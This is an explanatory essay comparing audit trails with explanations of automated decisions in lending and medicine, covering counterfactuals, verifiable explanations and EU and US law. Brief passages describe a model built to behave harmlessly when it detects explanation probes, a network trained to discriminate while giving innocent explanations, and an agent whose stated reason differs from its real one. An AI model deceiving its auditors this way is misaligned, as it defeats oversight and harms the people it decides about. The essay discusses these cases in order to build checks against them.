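- the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
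- the defendant has more than three prior offences

The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge could read them in a few seconds, and a defendant could check whether the court had counted his prior offences correctly. The defendant could also see that the rules use age and sex, and object to that.

Credit scoring seems equally suitable. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a competition in which FICO supplied data on home loans and asked teams to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate as black-box models on the same data. If the lender in the loan case used an interpretable model like this, a log of the applicant's inputs and the model version would be enough to work out why the lender refused her and what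 she could change.

An interpretable model is not necessarily safer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. A readable rule can also be unfair, but experts and opponents can find the unfairness by reading the rule, and they have more time than the people in the experiment had.

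Rudin's approach is hardest to apply to tasks that need language models. Loan data consists of a few well-defined numbers, while the hospital's assistant has to read 60 pages of notes by many different doctors, and nobody has built an interpretable model that can do this comparably well. The hospital could still use interpretable software for part of the task, such as checking each recommendation against the patient's allergies. But that software would need an accurate list of allergies, and if an allergy is mentioned only on page 40, the hospital may need a language model to find it.

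## What explanations do that records do not

People who ask why an AI system made a decision usually want to do something with the answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for the person affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a different one. Engineers and regulators may instead want to find out whether a correct decision rests on a bad reason, or to predict what the system will do in the next case. To see how far records can serve these purposes, suppose the lender in the loan case kept a record that was complete and impossible to forge.

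### Two models with the same log

The lender could have used either of two models. Model A refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, regardless of address. Model B refuses anyone who lives in a flagged postcode, regardless of debts. The applicant's debt payments are 45% of her income and her postcode is flagged, so both models refuse her.

The log would show the same inputs and the same refusal in either case. Only the model's fingerprint would differ, for example 7ac2 for model A and d915 for model B. The fingerprint identifies the model but reveals nothing about its rule. The difference appears only when someone changes the inputs:

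| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Debts 45%, flagged postcode | Refuses | Refuses |
| Debts 35%, flagged postcode | Approves | Refuses |
| Debts 45%, unflagged postcode | Refuses | Approves |
| Debts 35%, unflagged postcode | Approves | Approves |

The applicant's log entry contains only the first row, because she never applied with lower debts or from another address. But the answer to her question is in the other rows. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) finds that people who demand an explanation from someone typically want to know whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. Most real models would give some weight to both debts and postcode, which makes the reason even harder to work out from a single entry.

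### Contesting a decision

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know what to object to. If the lender used model A, she should check the debt figure, since the lender may have counted a loan she has already repaid. If the lender used model B, bank statements won't help, and she should ask whether the lender may lawfully use her postcode. She can't tell from the record which objection to make.

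She could check every item in the record, which is easy with three inputs. But Wachter and colleagues point out that an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about one person. If she doesn't know which ones mattered, she has to check them all.

For some decisions, a record is enough. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light. The driver can't reasonably demand a full explanation of the ticket, and a simple description of the situation is enough. This works because the rule is public and has only one condition, which the video shows the driver met. If the lender published the 40% rule and proved that it had applied the rule, a refusal by model A would be nearly as easy to contest from the record, because the rule would supply the explanation missing from the log.

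### Learning what to change

If model A refused the applicant, she needs to reduce her annual debt payments by 2,100 euros to be approved. The same reduction would not help her if model B made the decision, and she cannot learn this from the log.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received one with an income of £45,000. This explanation is useful even though it doesn't describe how the model works.

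Counterfactuals have limits as advice. One may name a fact the applicant can't change, such as her age, when another would have named one she can. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several. Changing one fact can also change another. If she raises her income by taking a new job, she will have a shorter employment history, and a model that considers both might refuse her again. The lender may also replace the model before she reapplies. To protect her from this, it could keep the old model for her next application, or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated condition within a set period.

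### A right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose the lender's written policy is to refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40% of income. Both refusals comply with the policy, but model B complied only by luck. An auditor who compared the log entry with the policy would find no fault in either.

Wachter and colleagues connect counterfactuals with sensitivity, a condition that some philosophers place on knowledge. A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. Someone who looks at a working clock has a sensitive belief about the time, while someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment does not. Model A would have approved the applicant if her debts had been acceptable, so its refusal is similarly sensitive to them, but Model B would have refused her anyway.

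Counterfactuals can expose a bad reason of this kind. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They calculated what would have to be different for each of five students to have an average predicted grade. The two Black students would have needed a better exam score and to be white, while the three white students would have needed only a different exam score. All five explanations came from the same network, so the fact that a white student's explanation left out race did not show that the model ignored race.

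A record of many decisions can be more useful here than an explanation of one. If the log contains a refused applicant with debts at 35% and a flagged postcode, model A cannot have made that decision. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to uncover systematic bias, and a complete log provides the data for such analysis.

### Predicting the next case

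Statistics can distinguish the two models only if some past applicants had high debts or a flagged postcode but not both. Suppose each of the lender's first 1,000 applicants had either high debts and a flagged postcode or low debts and an unflagged one. The two models would have made identical decisions on all 1,000. If the next applicant has debts at 35% of income and a flagged postcode, the lender can't predict the result from the log, however accurate the log is. The lender can predict it from the explanation that the model refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of income, provided that explanation is true.

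Many explanations of complex models are of little use for prediction. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that Babic, at a 2022 panel, compared them to a court clerk saying that a judge denied parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The explanation fits that case but doesn't help predict the judge's next decision. At the same panel, Doshi-Velez compared a partial view of a model to a snapshot of a flat patch of ground that turns out to be part of a mountain. A counterfactual has the same weakness. If model A approves the applicant at 35%, she can't infer that it would approve her at 38% unless someone tests that too or knows the rule.

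### The limit that the designers of audit trails accept

Ojewale and colleagues, who designed the three-layer audit trail, write that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation".

Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a customer who complains about an unsuitable mortgage after using a bank's mortgage assistant, BankGPT. Investigators at the bank could quickly establish from the trail which version and settings were in use and who had approved them. But Ojewale and colleagues say the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to understand why the customer received unsuitable advice.

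Suppose the trail shows that an engineer changed the prompt template two days before the conversation. The change is an obvious possible cause, but the assistant might have learned to recommend that mortgage from the old customer service transcripts the bank trained it on, or the customer might have described a bonus as regular income. To test the template, the investigators would have to ask the assistant the same questions with the old template and see whether its advice improved.

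### How replay produces explanations

The best defense of records also relies on this kind of test. If the lender has kept the model that matches the fingerprint in its log, an auditor can rerun it with debts at 35%. If the model approves the altered application, it can't be model B. A detailed enough record, together with the model, can therefore provide some explanations.

Wachter and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a counterfactual has to come from the model as it was when it made the decision, so an organisation must either calculate counterfactuals immediately or keep "audit logs" of the model's state. They also suggested that organisations give auditors, or the people concerned, an interface for requesting counterfactuals.

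The auditor doesn't have to guess which change to try if the inputs are numbers or a few categories. Let x be the applicant's data, x′ an altered version, f(x′) the model's score for the altered version, and y′ the score she needs. Software looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the applicant's real data. The software increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

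d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Here k runs over the inputs, and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies from person to person. A change of 1,000 euros therefore counts for less in an input that varies widely. The formula also tends to produce explanations that are easier to understand because they change only one or two inputs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the deviation is 10,000 euros for income and 3,000 euros for annual debt payments. To satisfy model A, the applicant could either earn 5,250 euros more (a distance of 0.525) or reduce her annual debt payments by 2,100 euros (a distance of 0.7). The software would report the higher income as the smallest change, although she might find it easier to repay a loan. Any choice of formula involves a judgement about which changes are small, and that judgement cannot be derived from the log or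 the model.

### Where replay becomes difficult

The lender's model has few inputs and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The hospital's clinical assistant, which recommended amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, is harder to replay.

Language models choose their words partly at random. If the log includes the random numbers, an auditor may be able to reproduce the original recommendation exactly. But if she deletes the allergy note, the model assigns different probabilities to the next word, and she can't use the old random numbers to find out what it would have written. She can only estimate how often each version of the input leads to amoxicillin. Suppose it does so in 90 of 100 runs with the note and 96 of 100 without it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it may be due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each version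 and the same rates, the margin would be about 2 points, and she could conclude that the note has a small effect. She still wouldn't know whether the note made a difference in the run that harmed the patient.

Replay also requires the original model. A lender that built its own can archive it cheaply. A hospital that rents one over the internet may find that the provider has retired that version by the time a patient sues. The hospital could then use the fingerprint to recognise the right model but could not run it. To keep replay possible, the hospital would need a contract requiring the provider to keep old versions and run them on request.

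An audit trail may not contain the inputs needed to rerun the model. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues stores hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview of the text, and a model cannot be rerun from a hash. To allow replay, such a trail would need to point to a separate archive of full inputs.

AI agents add a further difficulty because they consult other systems as they work. Suppose a lending agent requests the applicant's payment history from a credit bureau, and the log records the reply. An auditor who replays the original case can give the agent that same reply. If she removes the postcode flag, however, the agent may instead query a property database for the value of the applicant's home. The log holds no reply to that query because the agent didn't make it in the original case. The auditor can query the database now, though its contents may have changed,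 or she can invent a reply, which would then partly determine the result.

Free text causes the most serious problem, because nobody can list every possible change to it. A loan form with 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million combinations of answers, and a computer can try them all if the model is fast. The patient's 60-page record might have 1,500 sentences. Deleting them one at a time, with 100 runs for each deletion, would take 150,000 runs. The mistake could also depend on a pair of sentences, such as the allergy note and the misfiled negative test on page 52, and there are more than 1.1 million pairs. Changes can also include additions. Wachter and colleagues note that an earlier method, which removes words to explain how software classifies documents, does not easily extend to adding them. In the allergy case, the most useful finding might be that the model would have chosen another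 drug if the note had included the words "do not give amoxicillin".

Automatic searches for the smallest change can also produce useless answers. Software can often change an image model's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people can hardly see the difference. Wachter and colleagues think this happens because the altered picture is not quite like any real one, and they want more research before anyone relies on counterfactuals for such data. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing realistic changes herself, such as removing the whole allergy note, but then she tests only the causes she thinks of.

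### Proven explanations

A lender that explains its own decisions has a reason to cheat. It may prefer an explanation the applicant can't challenge over one she could use against it in court. It could also use one model to decide and a more defensible one to generate explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this.

The lender commits to its model's weights and the explanation software's settings. For each applicant, it then returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that both came from the committed model and the agreed method. The applicant can check the proof without seeing the weights. The method is a version of LIME, which uses randomly altered copies of the applicant's data. To stop the lender from picking copies that suit it, the system derives the random numbers from a value the lender commits to in advance and another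 the applicant supplies.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit. Producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half and checking it took about 0.12 seconds, which is fast enough for a lender to use in ordinary loan decisions. But the models were very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six decision trees, so the results don't show that the method would work for a language model.

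A correct proof also doesn't make the explanation a good one. Suppose LIME is set to vary debts only between 43% and 47% of income and to leave the postcode unchanged. Model A refuses every altered copy because the debts are always above 40% of income, and model B refuses every copy because of the postcode. LIME then detects no effect from any input and produces the same empty explanation for both models. The lender could still prove that LIME had calculated both explanations correctly.

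Yadav and colleagues recognise the problem of applicants who are far from the point where the decision changes. Their remedy, BorderLIME, first looks for a nearby case with the opposite result and then explains the model's behaviour around that case. For the neural networks, this raised the time to produce a proof from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes. BorderLIME would help with model A, where it could find an approved applicant at just under 40%, but it would help with model B only if the search could change the postcode.

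A lender could also corrupt the model itself. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME with a system that behaved harmlessly whenever it detected the altered copies. In *ExpProof* the model's general structure is public, so a crude combination of two models might attract attention. But a lender could train a single network to discriminate while producing innocent explanations. If the lender then committed to that network, every proof would be valid. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a further proof of how the lender trained the model. They treat faithfulness and resistance to such attacks as separate requirements, and claim only to have made explanations verifiable.

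For the two simple models, a lender could avoid LIME and prove two runs of the committed model, one with debts at 45% and one at 35%. The applicant would have direct evidence of what the model does in both cases. Someone would still have to choose the second case, and a lender that used model B would have little reason to choose one with a different postcode.

### Checking what an agent claims about its actions

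*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) combines records and explanations in another way. Before an agent can use a software tool, it must submit a structured explanation that states the type of request, the chosen tool, the policy that permits the action, the expected effect and the level of risk. A server compares these claims with facts it holds independently, then allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. An explanation can never give the agent a permission it did not already have.

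Suppose a lender's employee asks an agent to export the files of five customers. Let p be the number of files in the agent's actual command, e the number in its explanation, and c the number that the request allows. The server requires

p ≤ e ≤ c.

If the agent tries to export 500 files, the server denies the action whether the agent reports five files, which fails the first inequality, or 500, which fails the second.

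Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, of which 96 contained a clear contradiction, and the system let none of those through. The system was less reliable when it involved language models, and Zhu and Wang report agreement in 156 of 224 of those attempts. In a separate test adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, ordinary security controls had already prevented automatic approval of all 12 harmful actions. The new check denied them outright, so that test shows only a modest gain in safety.

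The server checks what the agent does but makes little attempt to find out why. The agent must list the untrusted documents it has read, and the server can compare the list with its own records. The agent may also state whether a document influenced its choice, but the server only stores this statement because it has no facts to check it against. Zhu and Wang cite research on unfaithful reasoning as a reason not to rely on such statements. If a lending agent said it refused the applicant because her debts exceeded 40% of income, the server could confirm that they were 45% and that the policy allowed a refusal, but the claim would pass even if the agent had refused her because of her postcode.

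### Explanation and justification

Some scholars think the applicant needs a justification more than an explanation. In *Explanation and justification*, the legal scholar Hadfield argues for "justifiable AI" in place of explainable AI. Hadfield compares the output of explanation software to a brain scan of a loan officer. The scan might accurately show which region of the brain was involved in a refusal, but it would not give the applicant a reason, good or bad. The applicant wants to know whether the decision followed the rules of her society. A lender may refuse a loan because it expects to lose money, but not because of the applicant's race, gender or neighbourhood, or for an arbitrary reason such as the loan officer losing a poker game.

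On this view, technical explanations contain mathematical detail that means nothing to an applicant, and they don't connect that detail to any standard of acceptable conduct. Hadfield and colleagues have been exploring a licensing procedure under which an organisation could use an automated system only if human managers could adequately justify its decisions.

The two models show why justification can't entirely replace explanation. The lender can justify both refusals by pointing out that debts at 45% of income make a loan unprofitable. But model B refused the applicant because of her neighbourhood, which Hadfield lists as an invalid reason. To learn whether the lender's justification is the real reason or an excuse, someone has to find out whether the model would have refused her at another address. Hadfield accepts that causes matter "to the extent that causation is relevant to a rule".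 In lending this exception is large, because whether a refusal breaks anti-discrimination law depends on the reason for it.

Justifications can also mislead. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the research, warns that a justification may be meant to persuade users to accept a result without explaining how the system reached it. Its example is a medical system whose makers assure doctors that it draws on the best physicians in the country. The assurance may be true, but it doesn't help a doctor judge whether a particular recommendation is sound.

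*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues on political grounds that "mere justification" is not enough. A justification shows at most that a decision was right in substance, but people subject to power also have an interest in whether the right body made it by a proper procedure. An explanation can show which procedures officials followed and what evidence they used. A good audit trail could provide much of this, so the argument supports records as well as explanations. However, a record of approvals and inputs would not show which inputs decided the case.

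Other scholars would keep explanation but let the need for justification determine its form. Gillis and Simons argue that an explanation should depend on who has to justify what to whom, and that too much of the debate concerns technical explanations for isolated individuals. A regulator who wants the lender to justify its use of the postcode flag needs evidence about thousands of applicants, while an applicant who wants it to justify her own refusal needs to know whether the flag decided it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, also favours justification and reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require it for automated decisions.

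*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* doubts that anyone can extract the explanations people want from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead. That approach would probably catch model B, because a lender using the model would refuse every applicant from the flagged postcodes and approve everyone else, whatever their debts. But an applicant would still not know whether to repay her debts, dispute the flag or apply elsewhere.

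## What the law requires: records, explanations or both

A lender that gave a refused applicant a perfect audit trail but no reasons would probably break the law in both the European Union and the United States. The rules for securities trading and automated driving instead rely mainly on records and don't entitle the people affected to an explanation of why a system acted.

### Logs under the AI Act

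The EU's AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). If the lender bought its model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The duties below apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment.

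| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Start date for credit systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Provider | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Storage of the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Storage of the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
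| 86 | Deployer | An explanation for the person affected | Disputable: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives three purposes for the logs, and explaining a decision to the person it affects is not one of them. The logs should help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

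Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The lender only has to log events relevant to the three purposes. Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or other protections against tampering, so a log that the lender's staff could rewrite might satisfy it, although the Act has separate rules on cybersecurity.

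The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender itself to keep logs, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how the system operates, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is in use. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities among the reasons for the change. The new deadline for credit assessment is 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AI in products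 already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists an August 2030 deadline for certain systems intended for public authorities.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions to deployers must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that this requirement does not apply to a model without such features.

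Interpreting an output is also easier than explaining it. If the instructions define a score of 0.62 as a 62% chance of default, the lender can interpret the score correctly without knowing why the applicant received it.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the applicant herself the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

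A perfect audit trail would largely cover the system's role. For the loan, it shows that version 7 produced a refusal at 10:03 and that a loan officer approved the refusal at 10:20. The main elements of the decision are harder to cover, because Article 86 does not define them. The log records the debt ratio, the postcode flag and the refusal, and the lender might argue that these are the main elements. That list would be the same whether the lender used model A, which considers only debts, or model B, which considers only the postcode, so it is hard to see how it could be a meaningful explanation of either decision.

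*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. BEUC is an advocate, but its interpretation fits the wording better than the lender's, because a list of inputs alone would not tell the applicant what to dispute.

It is unclear whether she already has this right. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), which predates the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86.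 On this reading, the applicant could demand an explanation now. However, the postponed Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 covers no systems before December 2027.

Article 86 would probably not help the patient in the allergy case. It covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, while a clinical assistant that counts as a medical device would normally fall under Annex I. The hospital might therefore have to keep logs without owing the patient an explanation under the AI Act, though national medical law might still require one. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit the provider's logging duties for such products where existing safety law gives equivalent protection.

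### What the GDPR requires

The applicant may have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, an academic research programme, published an argument that the GDPR may limit the article's practical effect.

Two articles of the GDPR matter most. Article 22 restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender, for example, may make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented, but the applicant can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the applicant to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital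 71, part of the introductory text, and lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight in calculating her score. In October 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision. The city considered that Dun & Bradstreet had told her enough, although the company had provided nothing new since the judgment.

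CK went to another Austrian court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this explanation against records. Dun & Bradstreet would therefore have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court thought that only this information would make it possible to verify the company's account.

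The Court of Justice focused on whether CK could understand what she received. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. The court held that neither merely handing over an algorithm nor describing every step of the automated decision in detail is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

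Under this standard, a perfect audit trail does not satisfy the GDPR. The lender's log would show the applicant that the lender had used her income, debts and postcode, but not how it had used them. A longer log with every calculation would be the kind of step-by-step description that the judgment rejects. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that merely sounds reasonable, so if the lender used model B, it could not tell her that it refused the loan because of her debts.

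The lender could still use its records to comply, by replaying the application with different inputs and telling the applicant which change would have led to approval. The Court did not require this kind of explanation in every case, but it is probably the easiest way to meet the standard for a model with three inputs.

The case also shows why the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the ruling in 2025. If no other law had required Dun & Bradstreet to keep a log of her assessment, it could have deleted the log long before the courts settled what she was entitled to know.

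### Trade secrets and human reviewers

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected its method. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where disclosure would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or the data of other people, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

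This arrangement suits verifiable records well. The lender could confidentially show a judge its model and log, and the judge could check whether the lender's explanation to the applicant was true. A proof of inference might reduce the need to disclose the model, although the judge would still need to decide which altered cases the lender should run.

A lender might try to avoid these duties by having a person approve each decision, since Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". The loan officer in this case approved the refusal 17 minutes after the model produced it. Article 22 probably does not apply if she examined the application and could have reached a different result, but if she approved every refusal without reading it, the decision was effectively automated. A good audit trail can help show which she did. For example, the lender could hardly claim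 that she had considered the refusals if the trail showed that she had approved 200 of them in ten minutes.

An earlier ruling, SCHUFA, limits this way out for companies that buy credit scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note, explains that a score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with someone. The scoring company is then responsible for that automated decision, even if a bank employee makes the final one. When a person has real influence on the outcome, Article 86 of the AI Act may matter more, because it does not require the system to have decided alone.

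### Specific reasons in US credit law

US credit law requires lenders both to keep records and to give reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give its reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't simply cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It must also keep the application and the information it used for 25 months.

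The required reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to name the factors that counted against the applicant, but not to describe how or why they did. If the lender used model A, it could write "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. The applicant would know that her debts were too high for her income, but not that the limit was 40%. If the lender used model B, it would have to name her postcode, even if she could not see what an address has to do with repaying a loan. Naming her debts instead would violate the regulation.

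The commentary also allows lenders to choose between methods of identifying the main reasons when they use a scoring system. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. The methods can disagree, as these invented figures show:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
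|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Postcode | 10 | 30 | 28 |

The applicant lost most on her debts by the first method (25 points short, compared with 20 for her postcode) and most on her postcode by the second (18 points short, compared with 10 for her debts). The lender could reasonably list both, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. But even an honest lender has some choice about which reason appears to be the main one.

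In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that a lender can't use an algorithm so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The agency added that not understanding its own model is no defence for a lender. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the closest item on a sample form when that item did not reflect the real reason.

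These circulars are a weak basis for a claim today. They were only guidance, and the bureau has since moved away from regulating through guidance, withdrawing 67 such documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the bureau still supports the circulars. A lender that had a perfect log but didn't know why its model refused an applicant would still be unable to write a lawful notice.

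### Regimes that rely on records

Securities regulators have long relied on detailed records of automated activity. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires high-frequency trading firms to keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and give them to the regulator on request. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 lets brokers store electronic records in a system that keeps a timestamped trail of every change and deletion. These rules don't give investors who lose money on an algorithm's trade the right to learn why the algorithm made it.

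Automated vehicles are subject to similar rules. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, requires a recorder protected against manipulation. The recorder stores events such as the driver switching the system on or off, the system asking the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why, for example, the system braked too late.

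Such regimes can do without explanations to individuals. A trading algorithm does not assess the investor, so she has no personal data to correct and no application to improve. A pedestrian injured by a car can seek compensation without learning how to get a different decision from it next time. Many of the rules also concern facts that a record can show, such as when a firm placed an order or who was driving. Where the cause matters, specialists can demand further evidence and spend months on tests.

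Even these regimes sometimes require explanations for regulators. Under MiFID II, a regulator can require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies and the limits on its systems. The regulator can see what the algorithm did from the records, and the description helps it judge whether the firm had designed and controlled the algorithm properly.

Canada takes a similar approach to models in finance. Guideline E-23, from the federal regulator of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. The regulator will expect institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, rate the risk of each, and document, review and monitor them throughout their use. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) describes that date as a deadline for banks and insurers to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A log of decisions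 would not be enough, because the regulator would also want to know how the bank had chosen and tested the model. But the guideline is about managing risk to the institution, so a refused applicant can't use it to demand reasons.

Two US state measures, Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405, concern audits. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules to keep them independent of the companies they audit. An audit trail would give these auditors useful evidence, although an audit can establish only a limited amount about a system's alignment. Requiring an audit also doesn't give the loan applicant an explanation. Even if the auditor found that the lender's model relied on postcodes, the applicant might never hear of it.

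### Who has the evidence

A deployer that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often in different organisations. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but they may not log the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved, or the thresholds that turned a score into a decision. The provider may also update the model after the company has tested the system, which can change how the system behaves.

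Suppose the lender sends the applicant's income, debts and address to a software vendor, which returns the word "refuse". On the vendor's computers, one program checks whether the postcode is on a list, a model calculates a score, and another program compares the score with a threshold. The lender's own log could be complete and tamper-evident without recording any of these steps. Article 86 would require the lender to explain the decision, but only the vendor could find out what caused it.

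The AI Act closes only part of this gap. The instructions required by Article 13 describe the system in general, so the lender can't use them to find out why a particular applicant was refused. Article 26 requires the lender to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The vendor has to keep its own logs under Article 19, but none of these articles expressly entitles the lender to the vendor's records of a particular decision. The vendor may also delete its logs after six months unless another rule requires it to keep them longer.

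CK's case was simpler because her claim was against Dun & Bradstreet, which had calculated the score and knew the formula. The Court's solution for trade secrets also works best when the defendant knows the formula, since a lender can't give a judge a formula it has never seen. The GDPR allows a data protection authority to demand information from a company that processes data on another's behalf, as the vendor might. The authority could obtain the evidence directly from the vendor, but the applicant would depend on the authority's willingness to investigate.

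The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. If the lender can't provide one, the applicant may have to sue to get the evidence she needs to judge whether she has a case.

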